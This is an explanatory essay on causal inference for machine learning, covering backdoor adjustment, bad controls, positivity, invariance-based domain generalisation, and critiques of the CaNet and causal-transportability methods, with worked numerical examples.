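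Confounding can also reverse the apparent sign of an effect within a single dataset, which is known as Simpson's paradox. *The Effects of Interventions* describes an invented study of 700 patients in which a drug raises the recovery rate from 87% to 93% among men and from 69% to 73% among women. Most of the patients who took the drug were women, who recovered less often than men with or without it, so the overall recovery rate was about 78% with the drug and 83% without it. Adjusting for sex reverses the comparison, giving 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

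### Choosing how to adjust

A single binary Z has only two levels to average over. With dozens of variables, there may be more combinations of values than patients, and most combinations will contain nobody. An analyst can then fit a model of P(x | z) to compute the weights, or use matching or regression. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) lists these as the usual ways to adjust once the analyst has used the criterion to choose the variables. In the drug example, a linear regression of recovery on the drug and severity gives a coefficient of 0.2 for the drug, because the true relationship happens to be linear. Some methods for training neural networks also build on the adjustment formula.

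None of these techniques corrects for a bad choice of Z. Pearl's 2009 survey, *Causal Inference in Statistics*, stresses that propensity scores are only an efficient way to estimate the right-hand side of the formula. If Z fails the criterion, weighting can increase the bias.

Weighting can also make an estimate unstable. In the example, the 50 severely ill patients who took the drug represent 500. If by chance 20 of them had recovered instead of 15, the raw rate would have risen from 0.84 to 0.85, but the weighted rate would have risen from 0.60 to 0.65.

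### Bad controls

Adjusting for some variables can make the estimate worse, so it isn't safe to adjust for everything in the records. Economists call such a variable a bad control, and Cinelli and colleagues go through the graphs in which this happens.

The table of 1,000 patients can also illustrate a mediator, with the same numbers. Suppose doctors decide who gets the drug by tossing a coin, and Z records whether the illness has become mild a week later. The illness becomes mild in 90% of patients who take the drug and 10% of those who don't. The graph is now X → Z → Y, with a further arrow from X to Y. There are no backdoor paths, so the raw rates of 0.84 and 0.16 give the drug's true effect, and the adjusted rates of 0.60 and 0.40 miss most of it. In the sugar-pill table, if X works entirely through Z, the difference between 0.74 and 0.26 is a real effect, and adjustment reduces it to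 zero. Whether those records describe a useless pill or an effective medicine therefore depends on the direction of the arrow between X and Z.

A collider can do damage even if it comes before both the cause and the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues give an example from research on social networks, which asks whether one person's civic engagement (X) leads another person to become engaged later (Y). Each person's altruism (U₁ and U₂) affects their own engagement and also whether the two become friends (Z):

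X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y

The path is closed, but studying only pairs of friends opens it. Adjusting for a variable measured before the treatment is therefore not always safe, contrary to a popular rule.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the hidden causes. In a linear model where every variable has variance 1, Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for Z changes the estimated effect by

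−abcd / (1 − a²b²)

where a and b are the effects of U₁ on X and Z, and c and d are the effects of U₂ on Z and Y. If all four are 0.5, the error is about −0.07. If they are all 0.7, it is −0.32, which is large enough to turn a moderate positive effect into a negative one. If friendship itself also affects the second person's engagement, there is a bias whether or not the researcher adjusts, and the graph alone does not settle which is larger.

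Birth weight may have misled epidemiologists in a similar way. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often. Cinelli and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do birth defects and malnutrition. A small baby whose mother does not smoke is more likely to have one of these other problems, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

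A descendant of the outcome is also a bad control. In nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, men's average height appeared to fall while nutrition improved. Part of the evidence comes from military records, and enlistment may have depended on height, the outcome under study, because taller men had better civilian jobs available.

Such an error can be large. Suppose that doctors again assign the drug by coin toss, and that 60% of patients recover with it and 40% without it. Of those who recover, 90% go home within a week, compared with 10% of the others. Adjusting for whether a patient went home early changes the two recovery rates to about 54% and 46%, which removes more than half of the estimated effect. But if the drug had no effect, the adjusted rates would be equal, so the adjusted comparison is still a valid test of whether there is any effect.

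Even the environment can be a bad control. Suppose E affects only X, while a hidden variable U affects both X and Y. Adjusting for E leaves the backdoor path through U open. It also removes some of the variation in X unrelated to U, so U accounts for a larger share of what remains. In the linear model of Cinelli and colleagues, the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e²), where e is the effect of E on X, so it nearly triples when e = 0.8.

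### What the criterion takes for granted

The first requirement is a correct graph. Data from a million more patients would not show which way the arrow between Z and X points. *Causal Inference in Statistics* notes that the influence of causal assumptions doesn't fade as data accumulate, whereas the influence of prior beliefs in a Bayesian analysis tends to.

Analysts can partially check a graph by comparing the results from different adjustment sets. If two sets both satisfy the criterion, adjusting for either must give the same answer, so a disagreement beyond sampling error means that the graph is wrong, though agreement doesn't prove that it is right. An analyst who is unsure which way some arrows point may still be able to proceed, because *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) gives conditions for finding an adjustment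 set from a graph that leaves those directions open.

The analyst must also have measured the variables in Z. If the only backdoor path is X ← U → Y and nobody recorded U, no available set satisfies the criterion. Other methods sometimes work, such as Pearl's front-door criterion, which uses a mediator. In the case of smoking and cancer, the mediator could be tar in the lungs. The method would then assume that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that the hidden cause does not affect tar directly. *The Effects of Interventions* illustrates it with deliberately absurd data, in which 15% of smokers and 90.25% of non-smokers have cancer. The front-door formula combines the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer, and here gives a cancer rate of 54.75% if everyone smoked and 50.25% if nobody did.

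The third requirement is overlap, which means that every value of X occurs at every level of Z:

P(x | z) > 0 for every x and every z with P(z) > 0

Epidemiologists call this positivity, and Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, include it among the conditions for identifying an effect. Pearl's definition of an identifiable effect covers only positive distributions. If the doctors in the worked example had given the drug to every mild case, the recovery rate of mild cases without the drug would be unknown. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) could be anything from 0.05 to 0.55. The weight for an untreated mild case would be 1/0. Similarly, if no camel in a collection of photographs stands on pasture, there is nothing to reweight, and adjusting for the animal's shape cannot isolate the effect of the background.

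Finally, the records have to represent the population the analyst wants to describe. In the curator's collection of coloured images, the path colour → S ← label begins with an arrow out of the colour, so it isn't a backdoor path. The empty set therefore satisfies the criterion. Yet the formula gives a probability of 0.9 for red images, even though repainting an image would leave the probability at 0.5.

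### The effect of a feature is not a test of its status

The analyst names X as the cause and Y as the outcome before applying the criterion. An adjusted difference therefore does not show that X causes Y unless the arrow between them in the graph points the right way.

The coloured digits make this concrete. The arrow from label to colour is itself a backdoor path from colour to label. It has no middle variable to hold fixed, and no set can block it. An analyst who overlooked this might adjust for the environment. With equal numbers of images from the two training environments, the result for red images is

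0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.85

the same as with no adjustment at all. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* avoids the trap by stating the criterion only for outcomes that are descendants of the cause. For any other outcome the graph already gives the answer, because setting a variable changes nothing except its descendants.

An adjusted difference can also be zero when a cause has effects. If the second switch of the staircase light is up half the time, the first switch has an average effect of zero, because its effect when the second is up cancels the opposite effect when the second is down. An analyst would have to look at each position of the second switch separately to find these effects.

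The best prediction for a patient given the drug depends on how the hospital decides who gets it. In the original hospital, if we know only that the doctors chose to give the drug, the best estimate of the chance of recovery is 0.84, because their choice is evidence that the illness is mild. The adjusted figure of 0.60 is right for a hospital with the same mix of patients that gives the drug to everyone or decides by coin toss. In the second hospital, which favours severe cases, the right figure is 0.36. A model that has learned 0.84 would be badly wrong there, and one that predicted 0.60 would be less wrong, but neither would be correct without information about how ill the patient was.

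## Why causal features should make the label independent of the environment

In the worked example, 84% of patients who took the drug recovered in the first hospital and 36% in the second. Once we account for severity, these patients have the same probability of recovery in both hospitals, 0.9 if their illness is mild and 0.3 if it is severe. Severity and the drug are both causes of recovery, and the hospitals differ only in how often each combination of severity and treatment occurs.

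The invariance argument extends this to causal features in general. If a model predicts the label from all of the label's causes, knowing which environment an example came from should add nothing:

P(Y | X_c, E) = P(Y | X_c)

The label Y is independent of the environment E given the causal factor X_c. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) concludes from this that the link between the causal factor and the label is the same in every environment. A model could then learn P(Y | X_c) from the training environments and use it in a new one.

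### What the argument assumes

Suppose the label comes from a rule Y = f(X_c, N), where N stands for everything else that affects it, including pure chance and any hidden causes. In environment e, the probability of label y among examples with X_c = x is

P(Y = y | X_c = x, E = e) = P(f(x, N) = y | X_c = x, E = e)

We want the right-hand side to reduce to P(f(x, N) = y), which doesn't depend on e. It does if

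- the rule f is the same in every environment, so there is no arrow from E to Y;
- N has the same distribution in every environment, so no hidden cause of the label shifts with E;
- N is independent of X_c within each environment, so no hidden cause affects both X_c and Y.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) states the same assumptions more briefly, allowing no hidden variables and no arrow from E to Y. If there were such an arrow, the label's relation to the features could be arbitrarily different in an unseen environment.

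Leaving out the arrow from the environment to the label is an assumption that also covers places where nobody has collected data. Training data can refute this assumption but can't prove it. If ten hospitals diagnose lung disease in the same way, that is some evidence about an eleventh, but the eleventh might still use a different test.

In the earlier example of smoking and lung disease, suppose that the assumptions hold and that 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have the disease, whichever hospital they attend. In district A, 20% of people smoke, and in district B, 40% do. The overall disease rate is then 10% in A and 15% in B, but a smoker's risk is 30% in both.

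A model's accuracy can still differ between the two districts. Since neither group's risk exceeds one half, the best yes-or-no guess is that nobody has the disease, and this guess is wrong for 10% of people in A and 15% in B. Each group's risk is the same in both districts, but the error rate depends on how many people smoke.

A more serious limit is that the data show P(Y | X_c) only for values of X_c that occur in training. If nobody in the training districts smoked, the data would contain no information about smokers. Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore assume that the causal part of the input takes the same range of values in training and test. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*,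 show that linear regression does not need such an assumption, but that without it no algorithm for linear classification can guarantee good results in new environments.

Suppose the only feature is a dose. If the label is a linear function of the dose, measurements at low doses also determine the label at high doses. But suppose the label switches from 0 to 1 at some unknown dose, and the training data contain only doses below 40 and above 60. Every threshold between 40 and 60 fits the data perfectly, so patients on a dose of 50 in a new environment could have either label.

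Full independence of Y and E is sometimes stronger than we need. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), requires only that the expected label given its causes stays the same across environments, and lets the spread around it vary within a finite range. This is enough under squared error, where the best prediction is the expected label. If the label is either 0 or 1, the two conditions are equivalent, because the expected label is the probability of a 1.

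### Following each path

A causal graph lets us check the independence without writing down any probabilities. We list the paths between E and Y and apply the rules of d-separation to each.

| Path | Nothing held fixed | X_c held fixed | X_c and X_s held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E → X_c → Y | open | blocked | blocked |
| E → X_s ← Y | blocked | blocked | open |
| E → Y | open | open | open |
| E → U → Y | open | open | open |
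| E → X_c ← U → Y | blocked | open | open |

The first two rows are the paths from the chest-scan example, where holding smoking fixed separates the disease from the hospital and adding the scan undoes this. The coloured digits show how large the effect can be. A high digit (X_c = 1) has label 1 with probability 0.75 in all three environments. If the image is also red (X_s = 1), we multiply the odds of 3 to 1 by the odds that the colour matches the label, which are 9, 4 and 1/9:

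| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of label 1 for a red high digit | 27 | 12 | 1/3 |
| P(Y = 1 given X_c = 1 and X_s = 1) | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.25 |

A model that has learned either training probability will be badly wrong at test time, even though it uses the causal feature as well as the spurious one.

The path E → Y has no middle variable, so nothing can block it. Suppose hospital B records lung disease only after a biopsy, which misses a third of cases. The recorded risk for a smoker is then 0.30 in A and 0.20 in B, and knowing more about the patients' habits cannot make the two equal.

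In E → U → Y, conditioning on U would block the path, but U is hidden. Suppose that smokers who work with industrial dust have a risk of 0.50 and other smokers have a risk of 0.25. If 20% of smokers in district A work with dust, the average risk among smokers there is 0.30. If 60% do in district B, it is 0.40. Smoke and dust do the same damage in both districts, so P(Y | X_c, U) is stable, but P(Y | X_c) changes with the share of smokers who work with dust.

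The last row of the table is the least obvious, because the path is blocked until we condition on X_c. Suppose half the people in each district carry a gene that makes them more likely to smoke and more likely to fall ill. Among smokers, carriers have a risk of 0.40 and non-carriers have a risk of 0.10. In district A, 80% of carriers and 40% of non-carriers smoke, so two-thirds of smokers are carriers and the average risk among smokers is 0.30. In district B, cigarettes are so expensive that only carriers smoke, so the average risk among smokers is 0.40. The gene is equally common in both districts but more common among smokers in B, so conditioning on smoking, the causal feature, creates an association between the environment and the gene.

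This example depends on the price of cigarettes. If the environment did not affect smoking, the path would not exist, and a smoker's risk would be the same in both districts despite the gene. A hidden common cause of X_c and Y therefore makes X_c unstable only if the environment also affects X_c, so the third assumption is stricter than necessary.

Blocking E → X_c → Y also requires conditioning on X_c itself, because a rough measurement of it leaves some association between E and Y. Suppose a fifth of smokers tell their doctor they don't smoke. The disease rate among self-declared non-smokers is then 6.2% in A and 7.9% in B, because B has more smokers and so a larger share of its self-declared non-smokers actually smoke.

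This problem is harder for models that read images or molecules, since they have to extract X_c from the input. Gui and colleagues consider molecules in which one group of atoms determines the property being predicted and the environment determines the rest of the structure. The whole molecule is a common effect of both parts, so it is a collider. Conditioning on it, as ordinary training does, opens a path from the irrelevant structure, through the molecule and the relevant group, to the label. Isolating the relevant group exactly would block this path, but a model that recognises the group imperfectly can use the rest of the molecule as a clue to it.

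In the graphs that Gui and colleagues use, the environment has no effect on the causal part X_c, so X_c is independent of E. This condition is easy to confuse with the independence of Y and E given X_c, but the two are different. Smoking rates differ between A and B, so smoking is not independent of the district. A method that kept only features with the same distribution everywhere would discard smoking, even though conditioning on smoking makes the disease independent of the district.

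### Whether the environment has backdoor paths

Most of the graphs above have no backdoor paths from the environment E, although discussions of this argument sometimes describe it as blocking them. A backdoor path from E would have to begin with an arrow pointing into E, and nothing in those graphs causes E.

If E is the cause and Y is the outcome, the empty set satisfies Pearl's backdoor criterion. Comparing the districts without adjustment therefore gives the total effect of living in B instead of A, a rise in the disease rate from 10% to 15%. The district affects disease through smoking, so smoking is a mediator and the criterion rules out conditioning on it.

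For invariance, we must condition on the causal features even when the environment affects them. We want to remove every association between the environment and the label, including the causal one, so that a prediction made in one environment also holds in another. The right test is therefore d-separation, which treats causal and non-causal paths alike and, unlike the backdoor criterion, allows conditioning on descendants of the environment.

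The backdoor criterion does have a place in the argument if we name X_c as the cause instead of E. Suppose the environment affects X_c, as the district affects smoking. Each way for the argument to fail then creates an open backdoor path from X_c to Y:

- a direct effect of E on Y gives X_c ← E → Y;
- a hidden cause that shifts with E gives X_c ← E → U → Y;
- a hidden cause shared by X_c and Y gives X_c ← U → Y.

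If none of these paths is present, the observed risk among smokers is also the risk that people would face if they were made to smoke. The link between X_c and Y is then both causal and stable, which may be why the two arguments are so often mistaken for one. When the environment does not affect X_c, the link can have one of these properties without the other. If a hospital misses a third of cases, the link becomes unstable but is not confounded. A gene that promotes both smoking and disease confounds the link, even though the link stays stable.

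### Environments made by selecting examples

The phrase "backdoor paths from the environment" is exact in one situation, when somebody divides existing data into a training set and a test set according to the examples' properties. E then records which set an example went into. The example's properties affect E, and E affects nothing, so all of E's arrows point into it.

Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, analyse this case. One of their examples is a model that learns from the general population to predict heart disease from obesity. The model may do poorly in a drug rehabilitation facility with many former smokers, who are often underweight but at high risk. Smoking affects both who is in the facility and who has heart disease:

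E ← smoking → heart disease

Suppose that, among people who are not obese, 40% of those who have smoked and 10% of those who have not have heart disease. If 20% of non-obese people in the general population have smoked, compared with 90% in the facility, their rates of heart disease are 16% and 37%. Once we hold smoking fixed as well as obesity, the rates are the same in both environments.

Their Proposition 1 states the general result that if the observed features and some further variables together d-separate the label from E, then the probability of the label given all of them is the same in training and test. Srivastava and colleagues add that when E has no children, d-separation amounts to blocking the backdoor paths from E, and they cite *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) for the equivalence. Without children, every path from E begins with an arrow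 pointing into E, so every path is a backdoor path. E also has no descendants, so Pearl's rule against conditioning on descendants excludes no variables. Assignment to the training or test set does not cause heart disease, so the whole association between E and the label is confounding.

Srivastava and colleagues introduce the condition as necessary and sufficient, but their proposition covers only sufficiency. The example of the curator who reproduced the coloured digits by discarding images shows why the condition isn't necessary. The curator's choices depended on the label, which puts an arrow from Y to E that no feature can block. But the curator's rule happened to keep both labels equally often, so the digit's link to the label stayed at 0.75 in every collection.

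Reversing the arrows at E can also change which features a model should use. Start with the first training environment of the coloured digits, and let somebody form a new collection by keeping every red image and one green image in nine. The graph is now

X_c → Y → X_s → E

and the colour is the middle of a chain instead of a collider. Holding only the digit fixed leaves the path from Y to E open. A high digit has label 1 with probability 0.75 in the original data and about 0.93 in the new collection, because the collection favours red images and most red images have label 1. If we hold the colour fixed as well, the path is blocked, and a red high digit has label 1 with probability 0.964 in both.

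Here the label's relationship to the causal feature alone is unstable, and adding the non-causal feature makes it stable. Statisticians call a change between training and test covariate shift if it leaves the probability of the label given all the observed features the same. A model that used every feature correctly would then not need to change. So whether to drop a non-causal feature depends partly on whether the environment shaped the feature or somebody used the feature to choose the examples.

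### Stable features that are not causes

The argument implies that causal features should be stable across environments, but a stable feature isn't necessarily a cause. Ahuja and colleagues note in a footnote that the invariant features in the literature's examples are often causal, but not always.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) classifies the exceptions. It calls a feature stable if the label is independent of the environment given that feature, and its Proposition D.2 works out where such features can sit in a causal graph. The proposition assumes that nothing else in the graph causes E and that there are no hidden common causes. It also makes some technical assumptions about how the stable and unstable features relate, such as that they are independent given the label and the environment. The stable features can then include

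- causes of the label, direct or indirect;
- effects of the label that are not also descendants of the environment;
- other causes of those effects, known as spouses of the label.

A blood test illustrates the second kind. Suppose that at every hospital, it is positive for 90% of people with lung disease and 10% of people without it. If the disease is equally common at every hospital, a positive result implies the same probability of disease at each one, even though the result doesn't cause the disease.

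The disease is not equally common in districts A and B because their smoking rates differ. As a result, a person who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the disease in A and a 61% chance in B. The district influences the test through smoking and the disease, so the test is a descendant of E and is not stable by itself. The test and smoking are stable together. A smoker who tests positive has a 79% chance of having the disease in both districts, because conditioning on smoking blocks the only path from the district to the disease. Stability is therefore a property of a set of features, and a feature that is unstable by itself can belong to a stable set.

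Smoking and the test together also predict much better than smoking alone. They separate smokers into those with a 79% risk and those with a risk of less than 5%, whereas smoking alone gives all smokers a 30% risk. Using only causes would lose this information without any benefit in these two districts.

For an example of a spouse, suppose that a recent infection can also turn the test positive. The infection is unrelated to lung disease, so it doesn't predict the disease by itself, but it helps us interpret the test, because a positive result is weaker evidence of disease in someone who was recently infected. If infections are more common in one district, there is a new path, E → infection → test ← disease. Conditioning on the test opens this path, and also conditioning on the infection closes it. To keep its predictions stable, a model that uses the test must therefore also use the infection,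 even though the infection neither causes the disease nor results from it.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* notes that if a hidden cause of the label is independent of the environment, its other effects, called siblings of the label, can also be stable features. In the beer reviews, brand is the hidden cause and comments on taste are a sibling. The comments predict the label equally well in every country as long as the mix of brands and the effects of brand are the same in each.

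### When finding the causes and generalising coincide

Arjovsky proves that under certain conditions the converse does hold. His theorem considers a predictor built on some representation of the features and says that three statements about it are equivalent:

- the predictor is invariant, meaning that no other use of the same representation would do better in any environment;
- it depends on the label's direct causes and nothing else, and returns the expected label given those causes;
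- its representation permits one best rule in every environment, and the predictor has the lowest possible worst-case loss.

The theorem assumes that the causal graph has no loops and that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. Every direct cause must affect the expected label, and the loss must be squared error or cross-entropy. The most demanding condition is that the environments include every possible intervention on the features, while the rule that produces the label stays fixed.

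The proof depends on the interventions that set every feature to a constant. Everyone then has the same features, so the best prediction is the average label. That average depends only on the values of the label's direct causes, because once those are fixed, setting the other features doesn't affect the label. An invariant predictor must give the best prediction in every such environment, whatever the constants are, so it must always equal the expected label given the direct causes.

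The same environments explain why no predictor can have a lower worst-case loss than the causal one. The causal predictor's loss is highest at the feature values where the label varies most around its expected value. An environment that fixes all the features at those values gives every predictor the same constant inputs, and none can have a lower loss there than the causal predictor.

For the blood test, such an intervention might be a contaminated batch of chemicals that makes every result positive. A model that uses smoking and the test would then give every smoker a 79% risk, although the true risk is still 30%. A model that uses only smoking would still be right. If the environments include this accident, only the causes are stable.

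Arjovsky states that the equivalence fails if we allow only some interventions. Fewer environments impose fewer constraints, so more predictors are invariant, and the causal one may be just one of many. This is consistent with the classification in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, where the environment may not affect the link from the label to one of its effects. Whether to use the blood test therefore depends on whether we expect anything to interfere with it, which we have to judge from knowledge of laboratories because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

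A real dataset contains only a few environments, usually far fewer than the full set in the theorem. Algorithms that search for invariant features rely on these few, so it matters where they came from. Dividing a dataset at random produces two samples of the same distribution, so every feature will look stable. Arjovsky warns that dividing it by an arbitrary variable can be worse, because this can create associations and destroy the invariance we are looking for. If we split the first training environment of the coloured digits into red and green images, a high digit has label 1 with probability 0.964 among the red images and 0.25 among the green. An analyst who treated these two groups as environments would conclude that digit shape is an unstable feature.

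## Adjusting for the environment when training a model

The invariance argument separates the label from the environment by conditioning on the label's causes. The second argument that goes by the name of the backdoor criterion keeps the whole input and averages over environments instead. It starts from this graph, with a further arrow from X to Y:

X ← E → Y

Here X is the entire input, such as a photograph or a patient's record. The environment affects both the input and the label, so it is a confounder, and the path through it is a backdoor path. Ordinary training ignores this path. With enough data, it learns

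P(Y | x) = Σ_e P(Y | x, e) P(e | x)

which gives more weight to the environments where inputs like x are common. The proposal is to train the model towards the adjustment formula, with E as the variable to adjust for:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_e P(Y | x, e) P(e)

Each environment's weight is now the same for every input, so an input can't make a label more probable merely by indicating which environment it came from.

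This graph contains the arrow E → Y, which the invariance argument rules out. If X met the invariance condition, P(Y | x, e) would be the same for every e, and the two sums would be equal. Adjustment can therefore change a prediction only if the same input has different label probabilities in different environments.

That can also happen without an arrow from E to Y, and then adjustment may not help. A coloured digit that is red and high has label 1 with probability 0.964 in the first training environment and 0.923 in the second. Ordinary training on an equal mixture gives a probability of about 0.944, and so does averaging over the two environments with equal weights. The correct probability in the test environment is 0.25. The environment affects the colour but not the label, so there is no backdoor path through E to close, and the adjusted model depends on colour as much as it would without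 adjustment.

### What the average is worth in a new place

In the drug example, E could instead be which of two clinics treats the patient, with half the patients at each. The first clinic sees only mild cases and gives the drug to 90% of them. The second sees only severe cases and gives it to 10%. The arithmetic is the same as before, so 84% of treated patients recover, and the adjusted recovery rates are 0.60 with the drug and 0.40 without it.

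Neither clinic has a recovery rate of 0.60 among its treated patients. The rate is 0.9 at the first and 0.3 at the second, and 0.60 describes a population that mixes the two equally. If the first clinic's share of patients falls from 50% to 20%, the adjusted rates become

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42 with the drug

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22 without it

As before, the difference stays at 0.20 while the level changes. A model that predicts recovery whenever the probability exceeds one half would predict it for treated patients under the old mix and for nobody under the new one.

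If the drug helps one group more than the other, the difference changes too. Suppose it adds 0.1 at the first clinic and 0.3 at the second, and the rates for untreated patients are the same as before. With equal shares, the adjusted rates are still 0.60 with treatment and 0.40 without. With a 20% share for the first clinic, they are 0.48 and 0.22, and the difference grows to 0.26.

The adjusted figure is the right prediction for new data if the mix of environments is the same as in training and the input carries no information about the environment. The sum doesn't include a third clinic with a different kind of patient, so predicting outcomes there requires a further assumption about how it resembles the first two.

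### CaNet's inferred environments

Wu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention*, apply this argument to data that form a network, such as users of a social network or papers that cite one another. Their method, CaNet, trains a graph neural network, which predicts a label for each node from the features of that node and its neighbours. In their example, the model predicts whether a user likes basketball. Friends who love sports are a good sign anywhere. Young friends are a good sign in data from a university, where many people are young and many play basketball, but not on LinkedIn. (Strictly, the data must mix the university with other settings, because two things can both be common in one place without being correlated there.)

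Such data rarely record the environment, so CaNet infers a substitute. At each layer of the network, an estimator turns the node's current representation into weights q(e | x) over K pseudo-environments. Each pseudo-environment has its own branch of the layer, and the layer combines the branches according to a randomised version of these weights. Training maximises

E_q[log p(y | x, e)] − KL(q(e | x) ‖ p₀(e))

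The first term rewards correct predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Since p₀ gives every pseudo-environment probability 1/K, the second term penalises weights that vary with the input. Wu and colleagues show that the whole expression is a lower bound on log Σ_e p(y | x, e) p₀(e), the logarithm of the adjustment formula with p₀(e) in place of P(e).

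CaNet's predictions still use q(e | x), but the adjustment formula requires weights that don't depend on the input. In the clinic example, an estimator that had learned the true P(e | x) would give the first clinic a weight of 0.9 for a treated patient, and the average would be the unadjusted 0.84. A penalty that pulled the weight down to 0.7 would give 0.72, and only equal weights would give the adjusted value of 0.60. How closely CaNet approximates adjustment therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, which is a tunable setting.

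A further problem is that a pseudo-environment inferred from the input alone is a function of x and random noise, so it adds no information about the label once we know x. P(Y | x, e) therefore equals P(Y | x) for every pseudo-environment that can occur with x, and averaging over them returns P(Y | x). If x fully determines the pseudo-environment, the others never occur with x and overlap fails. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the pseudo-environments match any real setting. Because the pseudo-environments can't supply the missing confounder, any improvement must come from how the branches and the penalty shape what the network learns.

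In the causal graph for their derivation, Wu and colleagues also replace the true label with the model's prediction. They argue that the environment affects the prediction because it affects the data that determine the model's parameters. But training has ended and the parameters are fixed by the time anyone uses the model on new data, so a given input leads to the same prediction whether someone set that input or only observed it.

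CaNet nevertheless does well in the paper's experiments. The figures below are for networks built on graph convolutions, a standard design. They are percentages of correct predictions, except for Twitch, where they are AUROC times 100.

| Data | What changes | Ordinary training | Best rival | CaNet | Ordinary, familiar data | CaNet, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | artificial features | 74.3 | 92.8 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 97.9 |
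| Citeseer | artificial features | 74.9 | 77.3 | 94.6 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| Pubmed | artificial features | 81.4 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 97.4 |
| Arxiv | papers from 2018–2020 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 61.4 |
| Twitch | English-language users | 63.2 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 75.1 |

The last two columns suggest that removing confounding isn't the whole explanation. On data from the training distribution, no predictor can beat P(Y | X), so replacing it with P(Y | do(X)) cannot by itself raise accuracy there. Yet accuracy on familiar Citeseer data rose by more than nine points. With a second standard design, based on attention, accuracy on familiar data rose by only half a point, but the gain on unfamiliar data was still large.

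The way the researchers built the first three tests also matters. They kept each node's real label and fed it, together with the number of the environment, into a random network that produced extra features. This gives the graph

Y → X_s ← E

which is the graph of the coloured digits. It has no arrow from E to Y, so the environment is not a confounder in the data where CaNet made some of its largest gains. Since the extra features come from the label, a model could also score well by learning to decode them in a way that carries over to new environments.

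The changes in the Arxiv and Twitch datasets occurred naturally. CaNet beat the next-best method by 10.0 points on the latest Arxiv papers, and by 12.4 points with the attention-based design, but by only about one point on the Twitch data in the table.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On Arxiv, accuracy on later papers fell when they dropped the penalty, which suggests that discouraging input-dependent weights helps. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the estimator with a plain average of the branches, even though the adjustment formula uses equal weights when p₀ is uniform. This second result is hard to interpret because, in the design based on graph convolutions, averaging the branches within a layer reduces them to a single ordinary branch. The change therefore removes most of the extra capacity as well as the estimator.

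### When the image and the label share a hidden cause

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, also aim at P(Y | do(X)), but from a different graph. X is an image, Y is the label an annotator gives it, and U is a hidden "concept", such as what makes something a waterbird, which influences both:

E → X ← U → Y

with a further arrow from X to Y. The environment determines only how images come about, for instance which backgrounds go with which birds. The confounder here is U, and averaging over E would not remove it.

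Mao and colleagues show that P(Y | X) can differ between environments in this graph, because the image is a collider and conditioning on it opens the path from E to Y. P(Y | do(X)) stays the same, as long as the annotators' rule and the distribution of U do too. The smoking example with the gene has the same structure. Among people who smoke, 30% have lung disease in district A and 40% in district B. Half the people in each district carry the gene, so if everyone smoked, the rate would be

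0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25

in both districts. This figure is invariant, but it is too low for actual smokers in either district. Mao and colleagues call P(Y | do(X)) a surrogate for the P(Y | X) of the new environment, and the example shows that the two can be some way apart.

Records of images and labels don't determine P(Y | do(X)) without further assumptions. Mao and colleagues therefore divide the image into X_c, the interpretable factors an annotator uses, such as the bird's shape, and X_s, the local detail, such as patches of blue or the texture of feathers. In their graph, the detail determines the factors and the hidden concept affects the detail, so the only backdoor path from X_c to Y is

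X_c ← X_s ← U → Y

Holding X_s fixed blocks it, which gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x_c, x_s′) P(x_s′)

where the sum runs over the local detail x_s′ of other images. To compute this, the method needs a representation of the first image that loses nothing about x_c. It also needs a network that takes this representation and a second image, and answers as a real annotator would on seeing the factors of the first with the detail of the second.

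The last requirement, overlap, fails if the local detail fully determines the shape, because each set of patches then occurs with only one shape. No annotator has labelled a waterbird's shape made up of a landbird's patches. The records therefore contain no value of P(y | x_c, x_s′) for that combination, and the network's answer depends on the assumption.

Mao and colleagues try to meet the requirement through the network's design. One branch receives the representation, and the other receives small, jumbled image patches that keep colour and texture but lose the overall shape. The researchers hope this second branch will absorb the unreliable cues. To classify an image, the method pairs its representation with patches from 256 random training images and averages the predictions. The researchers also tested the same trained network with a single pass instead of averaging.

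| Test | Ordinary training | Two-branch network, single pass | Two-branch network, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| Waterbirds on unusual backgrounds | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 26.9% | 26.0% | 28.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 17.3% | 14.1% | 19.1% |

The last two rows are for a classifier trained on photographs and tested on artistic renditions and sketches. It uses representations from MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method. On the digits and the waterbirds, more than two thirds of the improvement appeared without any averaging, so that part came from the two-branch design or the way it was trained. On the renditions and sketches, the new network did worse than ordinary training until its answers were averaged.

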